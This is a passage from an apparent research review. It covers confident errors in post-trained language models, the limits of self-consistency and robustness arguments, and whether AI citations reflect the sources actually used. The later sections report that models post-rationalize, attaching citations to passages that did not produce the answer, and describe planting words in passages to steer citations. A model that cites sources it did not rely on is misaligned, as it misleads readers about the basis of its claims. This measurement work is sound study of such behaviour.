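Here x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t, and T is the number of tokens in the answer. A confident error is a wrong answer with p̄ of at least 0.95.

The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061. The paper lists 1,366 errors for the post-trained Mistral-7B in one table and 1,630 in another, and for Qwen3-8B it lists 1,768 and 924. Both tables show an increase after post-training, but its exact size is uncertain.

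To see whether the errors were accidents of a single run, the researchers took 1,000 of them from the post-trained Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and sampled ten more answers to each question. At temperature 0.7, 68.4 percent of Mistral's errors and 72.3 percent of Qwen's persisted. The paper describes this measure once as a share of errors and once as a share of generated answers, so it isn't entirely clear how many questions produced the same error all ten times. Persistence was above 94 percent in both models at temperature 0.2 and fell to between 44 and 50 percent at 1.0. The correct answer appeared at rates of only about 7 percent for Mistral and 6 percent for Qwen at temperature 0.7, and 12 and 11 percent at 1.0, so higher temperatures mostly replaced one error with another.

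Self-consistency was almost useless for telling confident errors from confident right answers. The researchers compared 500 of each from each model, and agreement among ten samples separated them with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. This is partly because a wrong answer and a right answer tie when all ten samples agree for both, and ties pull the AUROC toward 0.5. Semantic entropy, which had reached 0.78 on base models, fell to 0.51 after post-training.

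These results cover only confident errors, which by the paper's main counts made up 5 to 16 percent of all wrong answers from the post-trained models. Self-consistency may do much better on the rest, where the probabilities are lower and the samples are more likely to differ.

The choice of test cases may also have made self-consistency look worse than it is. In another part of the study, the researchers used only confident errors that had stayed the same across at least five samples. If the 500 test errors came from the same pool, a method that looks for disagreement had little chance of catching them. The same table also implies that self-consistency could catch 95 percent of Qwen3-8B's errors with no false alarms, which is incompatible with an AUROC of 0.516. The persistence figures support the general conclusion, but a replication would be more useful than results reported to three decimal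 places.

The study also followed an open model, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, through the stages of its post-training. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258, 621 and finally 852. Confident right answers also rose, from about 6 to 25 percent of all questions, while the entropy of the answer's first token fell from 3.6 to 1.9. Post-training made the model more decisive whether it was right or wrong, so part of its consistency came from how it was trained to respond rather than from better information.

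### Errors on questions that a model can answer

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for errors on questions that a model could answer correctly, rather than errors that gaps in its training data might explain. They asked each question six times in a standard format, and credited the model with knowing the answer only if it was right all six times. Then they asked again with a different introduction. Some introductions told the model to be truthful, some gave it a persona, and others imitated ordinary requests for help.

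About 4 to 14 percent of the answers changed from right to wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

The researchers then measured how certain the models were of these errors, using the probability of the first token, the difference between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Even so, 9 to 43 percent of the errors counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. With semantic entropy, the range for instruction-tuned models was 15 to 31 percent. "Certain" is a looser standard here than in the study by Huang and colleagues, which used a probability of 0.95, because the threshold chosen this way can be well below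 0.95.

The formula for semantic entropy also differs from the usual one because it averages −ln p(c) over the clusters without weighting them by size. For clusters of 6, 3 and 1, this gives 1.34 instead of 0.90. A single cluster still scores 0, so the change doesn't help detect unanimous errors.

Simhi and colleagues found that high-certainty errors recurred across two kinds of prompt more often than chance would predict. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of errors that occurred under both kinds by the number that occurred under either. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the overlap was 13 to 27 percent for errors that semantic entropy classed as certain, compared with 4 to 10 percent for random selections of the same number of errors. Most of the certain errors therefore did not recur as certain errors under the other kind of prompt. Rewording a prompt may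 expose some mistakes that resampling leaves in place, so ten different wordings might be a better check than ten repetitions.

The experiment also shows a problem with using agreement to test knowledge. The researchers credited a model with knowing a fact when it gave six matching answers, and they had a reference answer to confirm that those answers were correct. With a different introduction, the same model could settle on a false answer with similar certainty. Without the reference answer, a user could not tell from the scores which introduction to trust.

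These percentages all come from open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and they may not carry over to much larger commercial systems. Greater size did not solve the problem within this range. Gemma-2-27B gave wrong answers with about the same certainty as Gemma-2-9B, and Qwen3-14B made more confident errors than Qwen3-8B in Huang and colleagues' main counts.

### Partial evidence and unrelated text

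The experiments so far gave the models no documents, so the answers could rest only on what the models had learned in training. Lathkar (2026) argues in *Anchored Confabulation* that a little evidence can make a model more confident in a wrong answer, so giving a model a search engine may not always help.

The argument concerns questions that take several steps. Naming the capital of the country where a novel's author was born, for instance, requires identifying the author, then the country, then the capital. If a document supplies only the author, a model may fill in the rest from memory and write as though the document had supplied it all. The final answer would then depend on the document even though the document supports only the first step.

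Lathkar tested this with 160 three-step questions and Claude Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The model received passages from a simple search, along with none, one, two or all three of the correct intermediate facts. A program rated the confidence of each answer from its hedging phrases and density of names. Lathkar then measured how well this confidence predicted which questions a more elaborate search, based on a graph of connected facts, had handled better. A score of 0.5 means no relation, and a higher score means the model tended to sound more confident where the simple search had done worse. The score was 0.613 with no added facts, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three.

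The rise after one fact fits the argument but is weak evidence for it. The score is not an error rate, although the paper describes it as evidence about the rate of confident wrong answers. Lathkar also added facts without changing the labels for which search had done better, so the score doesn't record whether the new answers were right. An increase of 0.043 is small for 160 questions, and the reported significance levels are for each score's difference from 0.5, not for the difference between one fact and none.

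Results from other models are mixed. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, scored highest with two facts, and Llama-3.1-8B's score did not rise with one. In a separate check, the model's agreement with itself changed in the expected direction, but not statistically significantly (p = 0.069). It is therefore plausible that partial evidence makes answers more uniform without making them more accurate, but this study doesn't establish that.

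Text irrelevant to a question can have a much larger effect. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) showed 21 open models true statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India," and asked whether each was true, false or neither. They then asked again after a list of 100 other statements. Some lists contained statements from well-known fiction, such as one that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others contained statements with made-up names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

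They counted how often a model stopped accepting a true statement that it had accepted before:

retraction rate = (true statements accepted before but not after the list) / (true statements accepted before)

For statements about cities, the median rate across the models was 51 to 53 percent after made-up statements and 17 to 27 percent after fictional ones. For definitions of words, it was 49 to 67 percent after made-up statements and 29 to 34 percent after fictional ones. The invented names were designed to have letter patterns like those of real or fictional names, so odd spelling alone probably doesn't explain the higher rates after made-up statements.

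The "familiarity" in the paper's title refers to how familiar the added statements are. The experiment doesn't show that a model is less likely to retract familiar facts than obscure ones. An exploratory analysis offers some support for that idea, since in 15 of the 21 models the retracted statements often involved rare or obscure concepts. But many other retracted statements were ambiguous or borderline, such as the claim that a violin is a string.

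In this experiment, the researchers always took the most probable of the three options, so a resampling check that repeated the original questions would have produced the same verdicts every time. Yet after 100 sentences about places that don't exist, the typical model stopped accepting about half of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before.

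## When does agreement between methods or models support a conclusion?

Samples from one language model share its weights, so they can also share its errors. An obvious remedy is to ask several models or check the answer by several methods. Scientists have long drawn conclusions from agreement between methods. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared several ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, and found that their results agreed. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought this agreement would be miraculous if matter were not made of molecules and atoms, as Stegenga and Menon recount in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (2017).

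Philosophers call an argument from agreement between methods or models a robustness argument. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms for machine learning, the target is now a conclusion about the world, and the modifier is the method or model that leads to it.

### Can false models agree on a truth?

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies." The lies are the simplifications that every model in ecology contains and that its makers know to be false. Levins proposed studying one problem with several models that simplify in different ways, and trusting the results they share.

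A standard example is the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, the model gives their rates of change as

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = −γy + δxy

The terms αx and γy stand for the natural growth of the prey and the natural deaths of the predators. The other two terms describe what happens when predators eat prey. Both populations hold steady when x = γ/δ and y = α/β. Suppose a poison kills both species at the same rate ε. It lowers α to α − ε and raises γ to γ + ε, so the steady number of prey rises to (γ + ε)/δ and the steady number of predators falls to (α − ε)/β. This increase in prey from a poison that kills both species is called the Volterra principle.

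The model assumes, among other things, that prey can't hide. Modellers later replaced this assumption with a more realistic one and still derived the principle. Levins would consider this a reason to believe the principle.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that this is confirmation without observation. Deriving the principle from a second set of equations adds no observations of fish. Suppose E is the observed evidence and R is the result. The probability of E given R is the same whether one model implies R or ten do, so E can't support R any more strongly just because R is robust.

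Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) defended a more limited role for agreement among models. In this account, agreement helps identify a robust theorem of the form "other things being equal, if this core structure is present, then this result follows." In the predator-prey example, the core structure is that more predators slow the growth of the prey, while more prey speed up the growth of the predators. Weisberg argued that such theorems can be confirmed to some degree even without direct evidence. The theorem does not establish whether the fish in a particular sea have that core structure.

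The dispute resumed in 2025, when Brian McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued that the existing defenses rely on learning tautologies, statements that are true by logic alone. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical truth, including that certain equations imply the Volterra principle, so deriving the principle from those equations can't change that reasoner's beliefs.

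Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, replies that real modellers don't know in advance what their equations imply. He proposes two rules. Modellers should become more confident that an assumption X is needed for a result when they derive the result from a new set of assumptions that includes X, and less confident when they derive it without X. When the Volterra principle survives in a model where prey can hide, modellers learn that the assumption about hiding wasn't responsible for it, and they can attribute more of the result to the core structure. They learn very little if they already expected the assumption to be irrelevant, and nothing if they derive the same result again from the same assumptions.

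Lehtinen accepts that this is still not empirical support. To connect it with observation, he uses indirect confirmation, which he illustrates with climate models. Several models might make different assumptions about clouds but share the warming effect of added carbon dioxide. If they all reproduce measured past temperatures and predict further warming, and both results depend on this shared core, the measurements lend some support to the prediction. Modellers also run versions without the added carbon dioxide, which typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C. These sensitivity tests give evidence about the role of carbon dioxide that agreement among models containing it could not.

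McLoone (2023), in *How to Think about Indirect Confirmation*, argues that indirect confirmation is unsound in general, though it can work when the claims are probabilistically related in the right way, as when they have a common cause. McLoone's main example is Kepler, who used data about Mars's elliptical orbit to justify a claim about Earth's orbit. Even if Lehtinen's climate example meets these conditions, the support may be slight. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* concedes that high confidence in a robust result would require showing that the result does not depend on any false assumption in the models.

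Dethier argues in *The Unity of Robustness* that agreement among models can confirm a conclusion, and that the degree of support depends on the same factors as it does for agreement among experiments. Lehtinen disagrees, partly because repeating an experiment can reveal how reliable it is, while repeating a derivation can't. Rerunning a language model at temperature 0 is more like repeating a derivation than repeating an experiment.

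### How much agreement is worth

Where the agreeing items are reports about the world, probability theory can say how much they count for. As Harris (2025) notes in *Robustness Reexamined*, accounts based on Bayesian probability typically use probabilistic independence to capture what makes evidence diverse. The strength of a report E as evidence for a hypothesis H is its likelihood ratio:

LR = P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

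The new odds on H are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose an inspector reports damage to a bridge with probability 0.8 if the bridge is damaged and 0.2 if it isn't. The ratio is 4, so a report of damage raises even odds of damage to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent.

Stegenga and Menon set out when the ratios of two reports can be multiplied. Each report must support H by itself, and the two must be independent both if H is true and if it is false:

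P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

P(E₁ and E₂ | not-H) = P(E₁ | not-H) × P(E₂ | not-H)

The second equation means that if the bridge is sound, one inspector's mistake doesn't make another inspector more likely to make the same one. Under these conditions, three reports of damage give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 that the bridge is damaged, or a probability of about 98 percent. If two of the inspectors copied the first, the three reports provide no more evidence than one, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

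Usually nobody knows for certain whether the reports are independent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that everyone copied the first inspector and a 90 percent chance that they all worked independently. The odds are then

(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8³) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2³) ≈ 20

| Reports of damage, starting from even odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent reports | 64 to 1 | 98% |
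| Three reports, with a 10% chance of copying | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Ten reports, with a 10% chance of copying | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Three or ten copies of one report | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Even a small risk of copying cuts the odds of damage given three reports by more than two-thirds. Ten unanimous reports are then weaker evidence than three. Ten independent inspectors would all notice real damage only about 11 percent of the time, so when ten inspectors all report it, copying becomes more likely.

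### When different instruments share a flaw

Philosophers have often assumed that reports from different kinds of instrument are independent enough. Ian Hacking, for example, thought we can trust a structure seen through several kinds of microscope because the microscopes work by "essentially unrelated chunks of physics."

The history of the mesosome shows how agreement between methods can mislead. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists looking at *Bacillus* bacteria saw what they took to be a new structure inside the cells. Philip Fitz-James, who named it in 1960, had preserved the bacteria with several techniques and had seen mesosomes with both electron and light microscopes. He also claimed to have seen them in living bacteria with a special stain. Other researchers purified mesosomes, tested them in several species and tried into the 1970s to find out what they did.

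Most scientists eventually concluded that mesosomes were artifacts, partly because new ways of preserving bacteria became available. Stegenga and Menon explain that Fitz-James's lines of evidence had all relied on the same technique for preparing samples, so the specimens had the same fault even though the microscopes differed. The second equation therefore doesn't hold. If mesosomes don't exist and the preparation creates something that looks like them, then seeing such a structure with an electron microscope makes it more likely that a light microscope will show one too.

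A conclusion can be true even if all the evidence for it shares a weakness. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could transform one type of bacterium into another. Critics pointed out that all six depended on the same purification method, and that the chemical tests of the time could have missed protein making up as much as 5 percent of the sample. The conclusion turned out to be right, but the six results did not support it as strongly as six independent ones would have.

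Agreement between different instruments can also fail to support a conclusion even when the instruments have no fault in common. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective whose suspects are evenly divided between people from La Jolla and people from elsewhere. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Each trait occurs in 60 percent of the La Jolla suspects and 40 percent of the others, so either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is a La Jolla suspect from 50 to 60 percent. But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40 percent of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33 percent. The example is contrived, as Stegenga and Menon admit, but it shows that using different laboratory methods doesn't guarantee that the evidence is independent with respect to a particular hypothesis.

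### Many samples and several models

Repeated samples from one language model are independent in the sense that each comes from a separate random draw, but this makes them independent evidence about the model. If fifty samples give the same answer, it is almost certainly the one the model gives most often. How strongly this supports the answer depends on how often the model's most frequent answers are right.

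```
truth of X ---> does the model favor X? ---> sample 1

---> sample 2

---> sample 3
```

In the simplest case, where the model either favors answer X or doesn't, no number of samples can support X more strongly than the ratio

P(model favors X | X is true) / P(model favors X | X is false)

If this ratio is 4, even odds can rise to at most 4 to 1. Persistent errors are cases where the model favors X but X is false.

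Using several models can raise the limit if they differ in a way that matters. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, suggests that one way to apply robustness analysis to machine learning is to train different models on the same data while varying such things as the seed, a number that sets the random choices made in training. If the models all give the same answer, that answer probably doesn't depend on the seed. By Lehtinen's rules, the seed would be an assumption that proved dispensable, while the training data would be part of every derivation. A falsehood in the data could therefore reach all the models, just as the fault in the preparation reached all the microscopes.

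Models from different companies differ in more than their seeds, but their training data may overlap. Stegenga and Menon point out that methods can safely share an assumption if it is well established, as wave optics is. Likewise, it does no harm if three models learned the capital of France from the same reliable atlases. But if they all learned an obscure painter's birth year from a single careless web page, their agreement supports that year about as much as three copies of one report would. A user who sees only the answers can't tell these cases apart. Stegenga and Menon say that even experimenters will often find it hard to show that their evidence meets the conditions for independence.

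It can be easier to ask whether one more agreement would rule out a particular rival explanation. Jonah Schupbach built an account of robustness on this idea in 2018. In the painter's case, the rival explanation is that all the models learned from the same page. A parish register with the same year could rule this out, but a fourth model trained on that page could not, because it would give the same year anyway. Lehtinen accepts the basic intuition but thinks Schupbach's formal version demands too much, because it requires the next agreement to be almost certain if the hypothesis is true. A tester can apply the intuition by looking for a check that would fail for a different reason.

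### What if an answer had to survive every small change?

Independence concerns agreement between sources. Hornischer instead examines how robust a single model can be, and proves that one natural requirement for robustness is too strong.

Suppose that a program classifies pictures of handwritten digits, and that we trust it to recognize a 2 only if no small change to a picture can make it stop doing so. "Small" means that the distance d between the two pictures is below some fixed size ε. If φ is a behavior, such as answering "2", and s and s′ are any two permitted inputs, the demand is

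if the program shows φ on s and d(s, s′) < ε, then it shows φ on s′

A simpler program makes the consequence easy to see. It reads a temperature and prints "hot" above 30 degrees. Let ε be 1 degree.

1. The program prints "hot" at 30.5 degrees.
2. A reading of 29.6 is less than 1 degree away, so the program must print "hot" there too.
3. The demand also applies to 29.6, so the program must print "hot" at 28.7.
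4. After 34 such steps the reading is below freezing, and the program must still print "hot".

The only programs that meet the demand print "hot" at every temperature or at none. The same argument works for pictures if small steps through realistic images can turn any picture into any other, such as a 2 into a 7. Hornischer finds this assumption plausible but doesn't defend it at length. If the inputs fall into separate clusters with gaps of at least ε between them, the behavior has to be constant only within each cluster. This is harmless when all the inputs in a cluster need the same answer, but it is a problem when inputs that need different answers lie close together.

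A small change to a document can often change the answer it supports. Changing one word turns "The capital of France is Paris" into "The capital of France is Tokyo", so a model that kept its answer through every one-word change could not be following the document. It would be excessively invariant, as some image classifiers are. Allowing only changes that preserve the meaning helps, but meaning can also drift in small steps. "Most patients recovered" is close to "many patients recovered", which is close to "several", then "some", then "a few". If each step counts as a harmless rewording, a perfectly robust model must draw the same conclusion from "most patients recovered" as from "a few patients recovered".

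Hornischer's main theorem drops the assumption about small steps and doesn't depend on any one definition of robustness. It relies on four principles:

- If a model shows a behavior robustly, it shows that behavior.
- Every trustworthy behavior is robust.
- If a trustworthy behavior is absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent.
- If φ is trustworthy, so is the property of not being easily tricked into φ, which means that on each input the model either shows φ or robustly doesn't.

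The proof adapts Fitch's paradox, an argument from the theory of knowledge. Suppose a trustworthy behavior φ has a borderline input, where the model doesn't show φ but would after a small change. On that input the model can be tricked into φ. By the last two principles, there must then be a second input on which it can *robustly* be tricked. Being open to the trick requires that φ is absent but not robustly absent. On this second input the model is robustly open to the trick, so φ is robustly absent, which is a contradiction. A trustworthy behavior therefore can't have borderline inputs. Since trustworthy behavior is also robust, if it occurs on any input similar to a given one, it must occur on all of them.

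One option is to let the permitted change vary with the input. A reading of 40 degrees can then tolerate a change of nearly 10 degrees, and a reading of 30.001 a change of less than a thousandth of a degree. This gives up the third principle, because no input lies robustly on the borderline. But this makes robustness too easy to achieve. Typical neural networks are continuous functions, so if one classifies a picture as a stop sign whenever its output exceeds 0.9, any picture it accepts can change by some tiny amount and still be accepted. By this standard, the network is robust in recognizing stop signs however poor its training.

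Hornischer finds a probabilistic version more promising. A behavior is robust on an input if it occurs with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.7, on similar inputs drawn at random, with those closer to the original more likely to be drawn. This allows useful behavior near a boundary and doesn't make every classifier robust. But a behavior can now count as robust on an input where the model doesn't show it, and we must still give up at least one of the other principles if the behavior is to vary. With a fixed threshold, several behaviors can also each be robust when their conjunction is not. For example, three independent behaviors with a probability of 0.8 each pass the 0.7 threshold, but the probability that all three occur together is only 0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

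Hornischer applies the probabilistic version to language models by asking how likely a model is to mention Paris when the prompt asks for a fact about Paris. A high probability does not show whether the model has any evidence for what it says about the city, and neither does agreement among samples.

### Agreement among explanations

Researchers also apply robustness arguments to saliency maps and other explanations of a model's behavior. Boge and colleagues have argued that agreement among explanation methods is a good criterion of a trustworthy explanation.

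We can test this proposal with the independence condition. Suppose three methods highlight the same region of an image. Their agreement is strong evidence that the model used that region if they would seldom all highlight it when the model had not used it. But Freiesleben and Grote pointed out that some saliency maps barely change when the model does. If a map highlights a striking object regardless of what the model relies on, its likelihood ratio is 1. Three such maps have a combined ratio of 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so even their perfect agreement gives no evidence about what the model used.

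Methods that respond to the model can still share a flaw. If three methods cover part of the image with a gray patch and record the effect, all three may be measuring the model's reaction to the patch itself. A method that calculates how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel would not share that flaw, though it may have others. Agreement is therefore a reasonable criterion only when each method has detected known differences between models and the methods go wrong for different reasons.

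Two methods can disagree without either being mistaken. One may identify the pixels whose removal would change the answer, while another identifies those that would be enough to produce it. These can differ when either of two regions is enough to produce the answer, since removing only one would leave the answer unchanged.

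## Does a correct citation show that the source was used?

Many AI search tools put a citation after each sentence of an answer, usually a number that links to a web page or passage. A reader may take the citation to mean that the passage supports the sentence, or that the system got the sentence from the passage. Comparing the two texts can show whether the passage supports the sentence, but not whether the system got the sentence from it.

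### How programs check support

Checking every citation by hand is slow, so researchers mostly use programs. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used procedure. A program splits an answer into statements, normally one per sentence, and pairs each statement with the passages it cites. A second model decides whether the passages entail the statement, meaning that the statement must be true if the passages are. The SNLI dataset tests the same kind of judgment.

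Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the passages P entail the statement s, and 0 if they don't. Citation recall is the share of statements that cite at least one passage and that follow from their cited passages taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that belong to such a statement and are not irrelevant. A citation c is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the statement alone and the other cited passages support it without c:

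φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(other passages cited for s, s) = 1

For example, an answer might have four sentences and five citations, A to E.

| Sentence | Citations | What the checker finds | Supported? | Citations that count as precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | Each passage supports the sentence alone | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 2 | C, D | C supports the sentence alone, D is off topic | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | E | E is on topic but does not support the sentence | No | 0 of 1 |
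| 4 | None | Nothing to check | No | None |

Recall is 2/4, or 50 percent, and precision is 3/5, or 60 percent.

Citations like E are the hardest to judge. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, cited to a calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums.

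Both scores also depend on how the program divides the answer. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) points out that such metrics treat each cited sentence as a single claim and can't assess claims without citations. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model was asked how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. It answered that in the novel she is in a coma for three months, and attached citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" but not to "three months". Citations like these can raise the average precision even though the one fact the reader asked for has no source.

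### How accurate the checkers are

Researchers now often ask a general language model to judge whether a passage supports a sentence, instead of using a smaller model trained for entailment. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared one such judge, GPT-4o, with human assessors. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a system retrieves documents and answers with them in its context. The assessors and GPT-4o graded 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages as showing full, partial or no support, and gave the same grade 56 percent of the time. On another set of topics, where the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own, agreement was 72 percent. Seeing the grade may have influenced them, so the higher agreement isn't good evidence that GPT-4o was right.

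The human grades were not fully reliable either. Another person regraded a sample of the disagreements from scratch. For pairs that the first assessors had graded without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the first assessor 31 percent. Some assessors had overlooked a supporting sentence in the middle of a passage. Others accepted sentences that the passage did not support, perhaps because they relied on their own knowledge of the topic.

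More recent comparisons show somewhat higher agreement. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a language-model judge agreed 69 percent of the time on whether the cited sources fully supported a claim. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers rejected. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) reports that, on a set of 200 statements, its authors and the model Qwen3-80B had 81 percent agreement on a score that combines precision and recall.

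Leung and colleagues set a harder test. They put factual errors and misleading sources into a long report and gave eight language models 624 claims with their citations. Only 18.4 percent of the citations supported their claims, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right about 82 percent of the time. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which gives no credit for correct rejections:

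F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of good citations that the judge accepts, FP the number of bad ones it accepts, and FN the number of good ones it rejects. The eight judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75, with overlapping confidence intervals, and the expensive models had no clear advantage over the cheap ones.

Errors of this size make reported rates of bad citations hard to compare. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same answers to scientific questions. The checkers marked from about 3 to about 18 percent of citations as unsupported. The three checkers that the researchers compared in more detail mostly agreed on which citations were good, but when one flagged a citation, another accepted it 60 to 80 percent of the time.

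Goo and colleagues think much of the spread comes from strict checkers rejecting good citations. On 208 claims with human labels, the strictest checker accepted only 25 percent of the supported claims and rejected 97 percent of the unsupported ones. These error rates can't apply to the scientific answers, though. A checker with those rates would flag at least 75 percent of any set of citations, and this one flagged at most about 18 percent of the citations in those answers. The explanation may still be right, but only human labels for the answers would show which checker came closest to the truth.

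Choosing a better threshold helps only if the test cases resemble the real ones. The researchers collected citations known to be unsupported, sorted their scores from low to high, and set the threshold at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where n is the number of these citations, α is the share of bad citations that may slip through, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 bad citations and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. Flagging everything at or below it should catch at least 90 percent of new bad citations, provided they come from the same distribution. When the researchers set the threshold with passages that were easy to reject, it caught only 37 percent of the unsupported claims in the set with human labels, which were harder.

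### Citations that come after the answer

Even a perfect support checker could not show that a model had used its sources, because a passage can support a sentence it played no part in producing. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT answered ambiguous factual questions from memory, and a separate search then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The passages could not have influenced the answers, yet the automatic check rated about 27 percent of the sentences as fully supported by their citations. The figure was about 74 percent when ChatGPT read five passages first and cited them as it wrote.

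A model can do something similar within a single answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization: the model produces an answer from parametric knowledge and then looks for a document that seems to support it, perhaps just by matching words. By their definition, a citation of a document for a statement is faithful if

- the document is among those retrieved for the model,
- the document supports the statement, and
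- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Suppose a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and has two documents in its context. Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, and document 2 praises the city's nightlife. A citation to document 1 is faithful if the model got the answer there, but post-rationalized if the model already had the answer and cites the document because it agrees. The text is the same in both cases. The model might also cite document 2 just because it contains the word "Berlin", which is the only one of the three cases a support checker could catch.

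Language-model judges that see only the text also have difficulty telling whether a statement came from retrieved material or from the model's parametric knowledge. Confusing the two was one of the main errors in the automatic step that *CiteEval* (2025) uses to sort statements by origin.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization on the premise that irrelevant additions to the context should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them.

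1. The model answered a question from Natural Questions, using five retrieved passages.
2. The researchers took a short piece of the answer that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered document in its context, and the researchers checked whether it now cited that document.

The model cited the altered document in 12 percent of tests when the document was a random one, 57 percent when the model had predicted it to be relevant but had not cited it, and 55 percent when the model had cited it for something else. The paper summarizes this as up to 57 percent of citations being post-rationalized, but that figure is the share of tests in the second condition where the model cited the altered document.

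The experiment had no control to show how often the model would have cited these documents without the planted words. Citations can change without any edit. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 write answers twice from identical search records. In 15 percent of cases, the model cited a particular source in one answer but not in the other.

### A reproduction with a control

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the planting test with a control. It tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth draws on other web pages. The model received five passages for each question and had to end every sentence of its answer with exactly one citation.

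The researchers took each sentence in the answer that had a citation, copied its four consecutive words with the most characters, and added them to the end of a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. They then ran the model again, found the sentence that best matched the original, and checked whether it cited the altered passage. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its context.

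The control is the same test without the planted words, and the difference between the two results is the attributable rate:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main test, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original input. Because the model always chose the most probable token, it would then repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage. The researchers also planted words in passages taken from other questions. For these they had to run the control, and the models cited the passage without planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

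The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. The researchers had picked these passages for being cited, so the control rate was 100 percent. After planting, 79 to 90 percent of the new answers cited them somewhere, so the attributable rate was negative, at −10 to −21 percentage points. Without the control, the 79 to 90 percent might look like widespread post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only the citation on the matching sentence, the attributable rate was between 11 and 20 points.

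They then tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents built from the same Qwen model. The agents' developers had trained them further by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outcomes more likely. The reward came from checking the final answer against a reference, although R-Search also earned some reward for steps in its search. The table gives the attributable rates in the main test, in percent.

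| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents did detectably better than the base model. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, so it could easily have missed an improvement of two or three points. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 points worse than the base model (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8).

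The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since the agent gets the same reward for a right answer whatever it cites. But the study can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it didn't include a model trained on the same data by other means. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, although they had been trained to run their own searches. This may be why Search-R1 declined to answer 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for the base model. Its rate is therefore based on a different set of questions from the base model's.

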